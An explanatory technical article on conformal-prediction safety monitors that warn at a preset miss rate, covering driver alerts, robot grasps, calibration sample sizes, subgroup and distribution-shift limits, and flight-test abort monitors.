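# Safety scores that warn when a preset error level is reached: monitoring deployed classifiers against a loss threshold

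## What it means to warn when an error level is reached

A safety score is a number that measures how close a system has come to an unsafe outcome, such as the distance between a car and the nearest other vehicle. A monitor is a program that runs alongside the system and raises a warning when a signal crosses a preset level. Engineers attach monitors to machine-learned models because these models can fail without visible faults. According to the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a system may stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictive performance or safety deteriorates. Much of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories.

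### A classifier with a limit of 10%

Suppose a car has a classifier that labels the lane ahead "clear" or "blocked" in each camera image, and its makers require it to be wrong no more than 10% of the time. To check this requirement with a program, they need a loss, a number (here between 0 and 1) that measures how wrong one prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The makers could instead assign 1 to answering "clear" when the lane is blocked and 0.2 to answering "blocked" when it is clear, because needless braking does less harm than a collision. The classifier's risk is its expected loss on a given distribution of images. With the simplest loss, the risk is the probability of an error, so the requirement is a risk of at most 0.10.

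Nobody can observe the risk directly, so the makers have to estimate it from images whose true labels they know. Estimates from small samples can be misleading. A classifier whose true risk is exactly 10% makes seven or fewer errors on 100 independent images about one time in five, so an observed error rate of 7% is weak evidence that the limit holds. The makers can also set aside some labelled images as a calibration set and use them to choose the alarm threshold, which is the value of the monitor's signal at which it should warn.

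A monitor can make two kinds of error. It can miss an unsafe case by giving no warning, or it can give a false alarm by warning when none is due. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of unsafe cases that get no warning. Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. As Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, a system that always warns has a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%, while one that never warns has the reverse. A bound on one error rate therefore means little unless the other is also known.

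Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the application. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) discusses an aircraft that taxis autonomously. A miss could lead to a hazard, while a false alarm could delay flights by disengaging the system or causing an emergency stop. The paper therefore puts reducing misses first and requires only a reasonably low number of false alarms.

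A false alarm rate also needs a denominator, because the literature uses much the same name for the rate per case and the rate over a monitor's whole life. At 1% per case, a car that meets 1,000 harmless situations a day produces about ten needless warnings, whereas at 1% over the monitor's whole life, only one monitor in a hundred ever gives a needless warning.

### A bad case and a bad average

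"The error has reached the level" can mean that the model's average error has passed a limit or that the present case is about to end badly. The makers' requirement applies to an average, so no single image can break it, but a driver who hears a warning will take it to concern the road ahead.

Warnings about the present case usually use a safety score. The benchmark *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which covers models that turn images and language instructions into robot movements, computes such scores as margins, such as the allowable contact force minus the measured force, or the gap between two robot arms minus the smallest safe gap. A score below 0, the safety threshold, counts as a violation. A score between 0 and a small positive number, the alarm threshold, counts as a warning, and anything higher counts as safe. A benchmark can compute the margin at every step, but a driver alert has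 to come before the outcome exists, so it relies on a surrogate safety score, such as the *predicted* distance to the nearest car.

Warnings about average loss are based on predictions that the model has already made. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how clinical models degrade, gives a simple rule, which is to warn when a performance measure such as accuracy, computed on recent labelled cases, falls below its value on the validation data by more than a preset amount. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) allows the limit to be absolute (warn once accuracy drops below 80%) or relative (warn once it drops 5% below training accuracy). In the relative version, the user sets a tolerance for how much the risk may rise without a warning, and a change in the data counts as a harmful shift only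 if it pushes the risk beyond that tolerance. For example, more patients may have a disease during a flu season without the classifier doing any worse, and an alarm would then cause needless delay and expense. Where the data keep changing, the quantity to watch is the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all predictions since monitoring began.

A monitor of average error and a monitor of the distance to the nearest car can disagree on the same day and both be correct. Suppose the lane classifier processes 1,000 images a day. On Monday it makes 60 errors, one of which is the output "clear" with a stopped car four metres ahead. The error rate is 6%, which is within the limit, so the error monitor correctly gives no warning, though the driver badly needs one. On Tuesday fog causes 180 errors, all of them the output "blocked" when the lane is empty, and no other vehicle comes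 near. The error rate is 18%, far over the limit, so the error monitor warns, while the distance monitor correctly does not.

The two warnings also call for different responses. A driver can brake in response to a warning about the current case if it arrives in time. The average-error rules above need true labels, which arrive after the prediction, sometimes long after, so their warnings come too late to help with the cases that triggered them. They can still prompt changes such as retraining the model or restricting its use.

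The guarantees tend to differ as well. Luo and colleagues bound the miss rate of a warning about the present case. Podkopaev and Ramdas bound the probability that their monitor ever gives a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a more recent paper on average error, likewise controls false alarms first and then tries to shorten the detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful shift and the warning. Logic doesn't require this pairing, but it means that a warning system described as "guaranteed" does not necessarily catch most dangers.

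### Exchangeability and ranks

Several of the guarantees come from conformal prediction, a method that obtains error bounds by ranking a new example's score among calibration scores. The method works with any model, however inaccurate, and any distribution of data, but it requires the data to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines data as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, and so do draws without replacement from a finite set. Exchangeable values can also be dependent. In one of the

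book's examples, two values are each 0 or 1, the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. The values are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities the same, but if the first is 0, the second is 1 with probability 3/4. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives a more practical example, in which independent measurements all contain the same unknown random offset, as readings from one faulty sensor might. A trend breaks exchangeability. For example, if the makers collect their calibration set in summer and the car then drives in fog, the new cases are no longer interchangeable with the old ones.

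Suppose nine past situations ended dangerously, and shortly before each one the car's software predicted these distances to the nearest vehicle, in metres: 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 17. If a tenth dangerous situation is exchangeable with these nine, every ordering of the ten predicted distances has the same probability. Leaving ties aside, the tenth distance is therefore equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, and it is the largest with probability 1/10. A monitor that warns whenever the predicted distance is 17 metres or less will miss the tenth situation with probability 1/10, and one that warns only at 14 metres or less will miss it with probability 2/10. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the same idea as the key intuition behind the proofs: given the unordered collection of values, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. Kuchibhotla breaks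 ties by adding small random numbers.

The argument doesn't assume that the predictions are good. If the software were so poor that dangerous situations came with predicted distances of up to 60 metres, the alarm threshold would move to 60 metres and the bound on misses would still hold, but the driver would get more false alarms.

For an error level α and n calibration scores, the rule is to take the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number, counting from the lowest. With nine scores and α = 0.10, the position is 9, which is the largest score. With α = 0.05, it is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the monitor can keep the bound only by warning every time. Avoiding this at α = 0.05 requires at least 19 past dangers, which can be hard to get where dangers are rare or expensive to record.

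The figure of 1/10 is a marginal guarantee, which averages over possible calibration sets and new cases. The makers have only one calibration set, however, and it may be an unlucky one. If the draws are independent, about 13% of sets of nine have a largest value that more than a fifth of dangerous situations exceed. The guarantee also doesn't extend to subgroups such as night driving. A high-probability guarantee is stricter because it bounds the error of the monitor in use for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, but it generally requires more data.

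Luo and colleagues describe a further limit. Each new case has to be exchangeable with the calibration set, but the new cases may depend on one another, as successive moments of one drive do, and then the misses can cluster. This may matter to a company with a large fleet, but it matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision.

### Where the phrase comes from

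The description of a safety score that warns at a preset error level comes from *CONFIDERAI* (Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues, 2023), a paper on conformal prediction for classifiers made of if-then rules. Its introduction lists earlier work that uses conformal prediction to control false positives or false negatives, including the 2022 version of the paper by Luo and colleagues. *CONFIDERAI* summarizes that paper as introducing a safety score that "warns the system when a predefined level of error is reached".

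The summary merges two numbers that Luo and colleagues keep apart. One is the safety threshold, which they write f₀. It applies to the outcome: a situation is unsafe if its true safety score f(Z), where Z stands for what really happens, falls below f₀. The other is the permitted miss rate ε. Their definition of a safe warning system joins the two in one line:

Pr[warning | f(Z) < f₀] ≥ 1 − ε.

At least a share 1 − ε of the situations whose outcome falls below the safety threshold f₀ must come with a warning. The threshold f₀ is a distance or a time, and ε is a probability. Raising f₀ makes more situations count as dangerous, and raising ε lets more of the dangerous ones pass without a warning. In their driving experiments, Luo and colleagues vary f₀ with ε held at 0.05, then vary ε with f₀ held at 25 on a weighted scale of distance. Their algorithm uses ε and the calibration set to compute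 a third number, the alarm threshold on the predicted distance.

Read literally, the phrase fits neither number well. This monitor does not count errors as they occur and warn once they reach ε, a bound the designers choose beforehand. Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor that does accumulate errors and warn at a limit, but for a different purpose.

The slip is small, a single clause in a survey of related work, and the notation probably contributed to it. A later paper from an overlapping group, *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024), uses "error level" for the permitted probability that an input falls in the region marked safe and is unsafe, and writes it as ε. Podkopaev and Ramdas write their tolerance as ε with a subscript. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, ε is the width of the warning band, in units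 such as force or distance.

Since neither the words nor the symbols are reliable, it is safer to check four things about any such monitor: what it scores, what sets its alarm threshold, which error its guarantee bounds, and what assumption the bound requires. The driver alert of Luo and colleagues scores the predicted distance to the nearest car, sets its threshold by a ranking among past dangerous cases, and bounds the miss rate, assuming exchangeability. The monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas scores the losses on past predictions, sets its threshold at the risk before deployment plus a tolerance, and bounds the chance of ever giving a false alarm, assuming independent data and a bounded loss.

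## Driver alerts and robot grasps: bounding missed dangers with few examples

Recordings of dangerous driving are scarce and expensive to collect. In 2022 Luo and colleagues showed that 30 of them are enough to guarantee that a driver alert misses at most 5% of dangerous situations, provided the guarantee is marginal. A perfect result on 30 independent dangers would still be weak evidence about a particular finished alert's miss rate, because an alert that misses 5% of dangers would warn in all 30 about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰).

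Luo and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in September 2021 and published an extended version in 2023. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Luo et al.'s bound on misses with the usual approach to detecting anomalies in robots, which bounds false alarms.

### From a simulated future to a warning

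When the car's software decides whether to warn the driver, it has current observations X, such as the positions of nearby vehicles. A simulator uses them to predict a future Y. The true future Z is still unknown, and the paper defines it as what would happen without a warning, since a driver who heeds one may change the outcome. The designer supplies the safety score f(Z), the safety threshold f₀ and the surrogate safety score g(Y). For the driver alert, f and g are the same formula, a distance to the nearest car, applied to Z and to Y. f and g differ in other applications. For a robot that picks up objects, for example, Z is whether the grasp succeeds, and g(Y) can be a neural network's predicted probability of success.

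Luo and colleagues use f₀ only to decide which past outcomes count as unsafe. They set the alarm threshold on g(Y) using the permitted miss rate ε and the past data. If the simulator were perfect, the monitor could simply warn whenever g(Y) fell below f₀. But real traffic is hard to predict, and with a simulator that tends to overestimate distances, this rule would miss many dangers.

The false alarm rate here is Pr[warning | f(Z) ≥ f₀], the share of safe situations in which the monitor warns. It has lower priority in the paper because a needless warning may be only an inconvenience. The experiments measure it, but the guarantee sets no upper limit on it.

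### The algorithm and its proof

Algorithm 1 takes a set of past situations, each with its simulated and true future, and one new simulation Ŷ. It has four steps.

1. Collect the surrogate scores of all past situations that turned out unsafe, A = {g(Yₜ) : f(Zₜ) < f₀}. Let M be the number of scores in A. The safe situations play no further part.
2. Count the scores in A that exactly equal the new score g(Ŷ), and draw a whole number U at random between 0 and that count. If there are no ties, U is 0.
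3. Compute q = (number of scores in A below g(Ŷ) + U + 1) / (M + 1).
4. Warn if q ≤ 1 − ε. Otherwise give no warning.

The numerator of q is the rank of the new score among the M old scores and itself, counting from the lowest. A low rank means the predicted distance is short even compared with those in past dangerous situations. The monitor warns unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all the situations that ended badly.

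The proof is the ranking argument applied to the unsafe cases alone. Suppose the new situation is in fact unsafe. If all the situations are exchangeable, the unsafe ones among them are exchangeable too, so the rank R of the new score is equally likely to be any of 1, 2, …, M + 1. The random number U keeps this true when there are ties. The monitor misses the danger if R is greater than (1 − ε)(M + 1). The number of ranks that do produce a warning is (1 − ε)(M + 1) rounded down, and rounding down removes less than 1. Hence

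Pr[miss] < 1 − [(1 − ε)(M + 1) − 1] / (M + 1) = ε + 1/(M + 1).

The extra term 1/(M + 1), which the paper calls the discretization error, arises because there are only M + 1 possible ranks. To reach a target miss rate ε*, the designer runs the algorithm with ε = ε* − 1/(M + 1).

With 30 unsafe examples and a target of 5%, ε is 0.05 − 1/31 ≈ 0.0177. The monitor then warns whenever the rank is at most 0.9823 × 31 ≈ 30.45, so it warns at ranks 1 to 30 but not at rank 31, where the new score exceeds all 30 old ones. An unsafe situation has rank 31 with probability 1/31, or about 3.2%.

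For example, suppose the largest of the 30 predicted distances is 22 metres. A new prediction of 15 metres that exceeds 24 of them has q = 25/31 ≈ 0.81, which is below 0.9823, so the monitor warns. A prediction of 25 metres has q = 1, so the monitor does not warn. A prediction of exactly 22 metres ties with one of the 30, so U is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the monitor warns half the time.

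The gap between the target of 5% and the actual 3.2% comes from rounding. At this target, for every M from 20 to 39, the algorithm warns unless the new score exceeds all the old ones. The largest of 39 scores tends to be higher than the largest of 20, so collecting 19 more dangers lowers the miss rate from 4.8% to 2.5% but will probably cause more false alarms. At M = 40, the monitor can withhold the warning when the new score ranks first or second, and the miss rate returns to 4.9%.

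Luo and colleagues recommend having slightly more than the minimum number of examples, about 1.5/ε* − 1, which is 29 for a target ε* of 5%. They say this is enough for "a 5% false positive rate", but their derivation supports 5% as a false negative rate, or miss rate. It implies nothing about how often the monitor warns in safe situations, so anyone applying the method should rely on the derivation rather than the quoted description.

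### The floor on false alarms

Algorithm 1 warns every time when it has too few unsafe examples. The paper's Proposition 2 shows that some false alarms are then unavoidable for any warning system that uses only the rank of the new score among T unsafe examples. If such a system has a miss rate of at most ε, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + T)ε.

The proof covers randomized systems, which apply some fixed rule to the rank with probability γ and otherwise warn regardless of rank. If the rule gives no warning for at least one rank, an unsafe situation has that rank with probability 1/(1 + T), so the miss rate is at least γ/(1 + T). To keep the miss rate at or below ε, γ must therefore be at most (1 + T)ε. The system also warns regardless of rank in a share 1 − γ of safe situations, so its false alarm rate is at least 1 − γ, and hence at least the floor of 1 − (1 + T)ε. If the rule warns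 at every rank, the false alarm rate is 100% and the floor still holds.

With nine examples and a target of 5%, the floor on the false alarm rate is 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50%. A designer can approach this floor by tossing a coin for each case. On heads, the monitor always warns. On tails, it warns only if the score is no higher than the highest of the nine. This monitor misses 5% of dangers on average, but in half of all cases it warns regardless of what is happening on the road. With 19 examples, the floor is zero and no longer informative. The false alarm rate then depends on how much the surrogate scores of safe and unsafe situations overlap, and if the overlap is large, no amount of data will help.

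The authors conjecture that the floor applies to all warning functions, but their proof covers only those that rely on ranks. A designer who assumes a particular shape for the distribution of scores might need fewer examples, but the assumption could be wrong.

### Twenty, 59 or 600 examples

Luo and colleagues present economy with data as the main advantage of their method. It needs a number of unsafe examples proportional to 1/ε, they write, while standard analysis in statistical learning requires a number proportional to 1/ε². The standard analysis they have in mind starts from a fixed alarm threshold, counts the misses on M unsafe examples, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the observed miss rate can lie from the true one. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the true rate is at most ε, the engineer needs

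M ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

even if the count of misses is zero. At ε = 5% and 95% confidence this comes to 600 examples.

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the fact that small error rates fluctuate less than rates near one half. An exact calculation is easy when there are no misses. If a monitor's true miss rate is above 5%, the probability that it catches all of M independent dangers is below 0.95^M, which first falls under 5% at M = 59. The same calculation works when the engineer uses the 59 examples to choose the threshold, provided the monitor warns at every score up to the highest score among them. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves both kinds of bound for conformal predictors in general, one with Hoeffding's inequality, which he calls "simple but somewhat crude", and one with the exact binomial distribution.

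The table below gives the smallest number of unsafe examples each approach requires, calculated from these formulas. The last two rows use 95% confidence.

| Guarantee | Miss rate at most 5% | Miss rate at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal (Algorithm 1) | 20 | 100 |
| High-probability, exact binomial count | 59 | 299 |
| High-probability, Hoeffding's inequality | 600 | 14,979 |

The values in the first two rows both grow in proportion to 1/ε and differ by a factor of about three, which is ln(1/0.05). Most of the advantage the paper describes therefore comes from comparing its method with a loose inequality. A factor of three can still matter a great deal when each example is a near-collision.

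The figure of 59 holds only if the monitor misses none of the calibration examples. If one of them is an outlier, such as a dangerous situation that the simulator predicted to be perfectly safe, the alarm threshold has to rise to include it, and false alarms may become intolerable. Allowing the monitor to miss one example raises the requirement to 93. Allowing it to miss 4% of the examples while still certifying a miss rate of 5% requires more than a thousand, because the data then have to distinguish two nearby rates. In that case, the requirement grows with the inverse square of the gap between the rates, not of ε itself.

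### An unlucky calibration set

The marginal guarantee needs fewer examples because it is weaker, bounding only the average miss rate over calibration sets. With 30 independent unsafe examples and no ties, the monitor's true miss rate exceeds 5% whenever all 30 calibration scores fall in the lower 95% of the distribution of unsafe scores, which has probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. This is the same probability that made the engineer's perfect test unconvincing, and Algorithm 1 doesn't remove it. About 4% of calibration sets (0.9³⁰) give a monitor that misses more than a tenth of dangers. The average miss rate is still 3.2%, because half of all calibration sets give a rate below 2.3%.

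For independent data, the miss rate given the calibration set follows a beta distribution whose spread depends on the number of examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general version, in which the variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) for n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α. The marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, while the distribution's tail determines how often an unlucky calibration set occurs. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90% correct, the true figure will typically lie between 88% and 92%, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

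Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue. They used conformal prediction to produce, for each image, a set of possible tissue types that should include the right one 90% of the time, and repeated the calibration with many separate small samples. With ten examples per sample, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that included the right type less than 85% of the time, close to the 20% that the ranking argument predicts (0.85¹⁰). With 200 examples, the shortfall disappeared. They object that the marginal guarantee suits a hospital that recalibrates with fresh data before each round of use, whereas real hospitals calibrate once and then treat many patients.

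The objection applies to cars too. If a driver picks a car at random from many makers, each with its own calibration set, the probability that the alert will miss a given danger is 3.2%. But each maker has only one calibration set, and every car it sells uses the resulting threshold. If that set was unlucky, the whole fleet has a poor monitor, and nobody will know until enough dangers have gone without a warning. Luo and colleagues cite as an advantage that their guarantee "always holds", while the statistical learning guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ. That is correct, but their guarantee is an average over calibration sets, including the unlucky ones.

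A maker can get the stronger promise by moving the threshold. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) describe how in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. They work on aircraft design, where data for a particular region of an aircraft may be sparse. They calculate that with 100 examples and a 90% target, about 46% of conformal predictors fall short of the target, and about 10% fall below 86%. To prevent this, they choose a minimum acceptable level and a confidence, then use the beta distribution to find which calibration score to take as the threshold. For 100 examples, a 90% minimum and 95% confidence, the threshold is the 96th score from the bottom instead of the 91st. This widens the prediction intervals, which for a driver alert would mean more false alarms.

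With only 30 unsafe examples, no threshold can guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, unless the system warns every time. Otherwise, the lowest bound on the miss rate at that confidence is 9.5%. Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse to decide how much data to collect, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does for programs that predict which states a controlled system can reach.

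The weaker guarantee has the advantage of requiring only exchangeability, whereas the beta distribution holds only if the calibration examples are independent and new cases come from the same distribution.

### Tests on recorded driving

Luo and colleagues tested the driver alert on two public collections of recorded traffic. For the simulator they used Trajectron++, an existing program that predicts the paths of road users. Their safety score is a distance with a speed-dependent weighting that counts a vehicle ahead in the direction of travel as closer than one equally far to the side. The score resembles the time to collision but changes smoothly. Luo and colleagues explain in the appendix to the 2022 version that the time to collision is infinite unless two vehicles are exactly on a collision course.

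The nuScenes dataset has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Trajectron++ had been trained on 697 of them, which left 105 for calibration and 150 for testing. Paths within one scene depend on one another, so the authors drew a single path from each scene. They then pooled and shuffled the data, split them again, and averaged the results over 100 such trials. Each calibration set had 50 to 70 unsafe examples. The miss rate stayed within the bound for every setting they tried, usually within one or two percentage points of the target, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. Results were similar on the Lyft dataset, which has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each, with about 50 unsafe examples used for calibration.

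These are the founding results for this kind of monitor, and they showed that an alert can bound missed dangers without raising an intolerable number of false alarms. However, if 50 to 70 of 105 scenes count as unsafe, then so does half to two-thirds of ordinary city driving, and the task is closer to telling near vehicles from distant ones than to predicting rare collisions. The low false alarm rate may not hold under a stricter definition of danger. The share of warnings that are false also depends on how rare danger is.

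Shuffling the data makes the calibration and test sets exchangeable, so the average miss rate had to fall within the bound, apart from chance and programming errors. Measuring it therefore checks the code more than the assumption of exchangeability. The false alarm rate is more informative because it could have taken almost any value.

In one further run on nuScenes, deleting safe examples from the calibration data, so that unsafe ones made up a larger share, barely changed the results. This was expected because the algorithm ignores safe examples. A maker can therefore concentrate on collecting unsafe examples, even if they become far more common in its data than on real roads, as long as they show the same kinds of danger.

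### Grasps, and a surrogate made of noise

In the second application, a robot should warn when it is about to fail to pick up an object. The surrogate safety score is the probability of success that an existing neural network predicts from a three-dimensional scan of the object and a proposed grasp. A grasp counts as unsafe if it fails. The data come from Dex-Net, a collection of simulated grasps.

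With ε = 0.05 the monitor missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With ε = 0.10 it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%. A warehouse could choose between these settings by weighing dropped objects against needless stops. However, the experiment does not test small samples. Luo and colleagues report that they had about 500,000 attempts that the network had not seen in training, and they used half of them for calibration.

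The extended version adds an experiment on the surrogate score. It mixes the network's prediction with random noise, first 75 to 25 and then 50 to 50, and finally replaces the prediction with pure noise. The miss rate stayed within its bound each time, but the false alarm rate rose with the share of noise, reaching between 90% and 95% with pure noise.

These last figures follow from the calibration. A score of pure noise is unrelated to the outcome, so the monitor warns equally often in safe and unsafe situations. The calibration makes it warn in a share 1 − ε of unsafe situations, so it also warns in a share 1 − ε of safe ones, which is 95% down to 90% for ε between 0.05 and 0.10. This false alarm rate is a baseline for any monitor of this type. At ε = 0.05, the grasp network had a false alarm rate of 11%, compared with the baseline of 95%. That improvement came entirely from the quality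 of the predictions, not from the calibration. A maker that advertises a guaranteed 5% miss rate has therefore given no evidence that its software can tell danger from safety.

### Misses that come together

Misses may cluster across a large fleet, but Luo and colleagues attribute this problem to the data rather than the method. They argue that when test situations depend on one another, the failures of any warning system will too, and the guarantees of statistical learning do not apply at all because they assume independence. They consider a weak guarantee better than none and suggest that a company could insure itself against the remaining risk.

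They also argue that clustering is slight in practice. In the 100 Lyft trials, the variance of the miss rate was 0.00096 at ε = 0.02, 0.0019 at 0.04, 0.0014 at 0.06, 0.0023 at 0.08 and 0.0024 at 0.10. They call these values very low and take them as strong evidence against simultaneous failures.

This evidence is much weaker than they suggest. A variance of 0.0019 means a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 4% target, so some trials must have had miss rates well above the target. Chance alone would produce about this much spread. If the test data also contained about 50 unsafe examples, as the equal split suggests, independent cases would give a variance of roughly 0.0015.

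More importantly, the trials could not have revealed whether missed dangers cluster, which would worry a fleet operator. Luo and colleagues took one path from each scene and shuffled the scenes, which breaks up any run of similar situations. To detect clustering, they would have had to keep the situations in order and count the misses within single drives, or on single days across many cars. They say their reassurance depends on the test samples not being highly correlated with one another, but successive moments on the same road usually are. The cars in a fleet also share an alarm threshold, so they can fail together even if every dangerous situation is independent of the others.

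### When conditions change

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of a two-armed robot, lists several ordinary ways exchangeability can fail in use, including changes in the surroundings, different behaviour by operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors. Luo and colleagues argue that collecting a new set of examples after a change is feasible because their method needs so few, about 50 in most of their experiments.

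That argument is reasonable for lasting changes, such as a move to another country, but less so for brief ones, such as fog that lifts by noon. The maker also has to notice the change and then wait for 50 dangers to occur under the new conditions, and the old threshold has no guarantee in the meantime.

Some of the same researchers built a separate monitor to detect when the data have changed. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, train a neural network to compare a sample from past runs with one from the latest run and guess which is more recent. If nothing has changed, any network will be right half the time on average. The monitor keeps a number that starts at 1, and multiplies it by about 1.46 after a right guess and by about 0.54 after a wrong one. It warns when the number reaches 100, which takes at least 13 runs even if every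 guess is right. The two factors average to 1, so without a change the number has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing under slowly worsening conditions, this monitor warned up to eleven times sooner than an earlier method. Its guarantee covers false alarms over the monitor's whole life, whereas the driver alert's guarantee covers misses in single cases. Luo's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Sample-efficient uncertainty calibration for reliable autonomous systems*, presents the two as parts of one approach, with one monitoring the system's inputs and the other its outputs. They complement each other but leave a gap, because no bound limits how long the shift monitor takes to detect a shift, and the driver alert's bound on misses does not hold between the start of a shift and the warning. The shift monitor also works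 best when conditions change gradually from one run to the next, so it offers little protection in a sudden storm.

### Rain, fog and night

The lack of a guarantee for subgroups matters even under stable conditions. Suppose a tenth of all dangers happen in rain, and an alert misses 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 2.9%, within a 5% limit, even though it is unreliable in rain, when drivers see less well. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a goal for future work is a guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining.

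For a small number of known groups, Vovk had already shown that the bound holds within each group if the designer calibrates each one separately. Algorithm 1 does this for the single category "unsafe". The designer could divide that category again into dangers in rain and dangers in dry weather, but this requires more examples. If a tenth of dangers happen in rain, getting 30 rainy examples takes about 300 dangers in total, and dividing further by darkness or type of road quickly leaves few examples in each group. Vovk also proves that an exact guarantee for every individual input requires predictions too broad to be useful, at least when inputs vary continuously. A warning system held to the same demand would have to warn almost all the time.

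Calibrating a detector separately for each driving condition can keep its misses within a preset limit, but sometimes only with many false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the confidence level above which a program reports vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, allowing it to miss 20% of objects on average. With a single setting for all weather, the program missed 25% in fog. With a separate setting for each kind of weather, it missed about 19% in every kind, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. In a second collection of images, the program missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when its setting was calibrated on clear days. Separate calibration brought the misses back within the 20% limit, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

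The program did not detect objects well enough at night. Calibration reduced the number of missed objects but increased false alarms, much as it did with the noisy grasp monitor. Using separate settings for different conditions also requires the car to identify the current conditions, and the researchers' attempts to recognize the weather from the camera alone failed to detect fog.

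## Test flights and robot arms: calibrating on failed or on successful runs

The driver alert of Luo and colleagues makes one decision per traffic situation. A monitor on a test aircraft or a robot arm makes one at every step of a run, and a single warning may end the run. Designers can calibrate the alarm threshold for such a monitor on failed runs to bound the miss rate, which here is the share of failing runs that get no warning in time. Alternatively, they can use successful runs to bound the false alarm rate, the share of successful runs that get at least one warning.

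### A quarter of a second's notice for test pilots

Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to measure aircraft dynamics that are only partly known. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, tested in simulation, that signals when the pilot should abort. The example is a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration N_y exceeds 0.5 g in either direction. The warning must come at least 0.25 seconds earlier, which is roughly a person's reaction time to a simple signal, so it leaves little time for the abort itself.

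The monitor can't calculate the aircraft's future exactly, because the aircraft's parameters are unknown. So Feldman and colleagues simulated flights with randomly drawn parameters until 50 of them became unsafe. They kept one moment from each unsafe flight, 0.25 seconds before the aircraft crossed the limit. These 50 moments come from separate flights, so they are exchangeable with the same moment in a new unsafe flight.

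During a flight, the monitor repeats four steps.

1. Collect the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, of six quantities: the sideslip angle, the roll and yaw rates, N_y, and the positions of the ailerons and rudder.
2. Predict these six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead, using a linear formula fitted to safe flights.
3. Compare the predicted state ŷ with the nearest unsafe example y_u and the nearest safe example y_s, which have gone through the same prediction step: s(ŷ) = min ‖ŷ − y_u‖² − min ‖ŷ − y_s‖².
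4. Convert s(ŷ) into a p-value between 0 and 1, and warn if it is at least the permitted miss rate ε.

The score s is a surrogate safety score. A low value means that the predicted state is closer to past unsafe examples than to past safe ones. To calibrate the score, the designers compute it for each of the 50 unsafe examples, excluding the example itself when they search for its nearest unsafe neighbour. To get the p-value, they count the unsafe examples that score at least as high as the new state, add one, and divide by 51.

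For example, if six of the 50 unsafe examples score at least as high as the current state, the p-value is 7/51, or about 0.14. This is above ε = 0.05, so the monitor warns. It stays silent only when the state scores higher than at least 49 of the 50 unsafe examples. On average over calibration sets, this happens in at most 2/51 (3.9%) of unsafe flights.

A p-value of 0.14 means that about 14% of the unsafe examples looked at least as safe as the present state. A pilot could easily misread it as a 14% chance of exceeding the limit, but that chance also depends on how often flights become unsafe, which the p-value leaves out.

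Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested on 500 flights. The average miss rate stayed within the bound, and the monitor rarely warned in safe flights. The monitor gave fewer false alarms than a version without the prediction step, a version that only compressed the readings, and a hand-made score that used the current |N_y|. It did not beat a hand-made score that used the *predicted* |N_y|.

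This last result is unsurprising, because the hand-made score already contains the limit that the neighbour score has to learn from examples. The neighbour score is meant for cases where nobody can compute the safety rule in flight, such as when the rule depends on a lengthy structural analysis or a pilot's judgement. The experiments did not include such a case, so they support the prediction step more strongly than they support the neighbour score.

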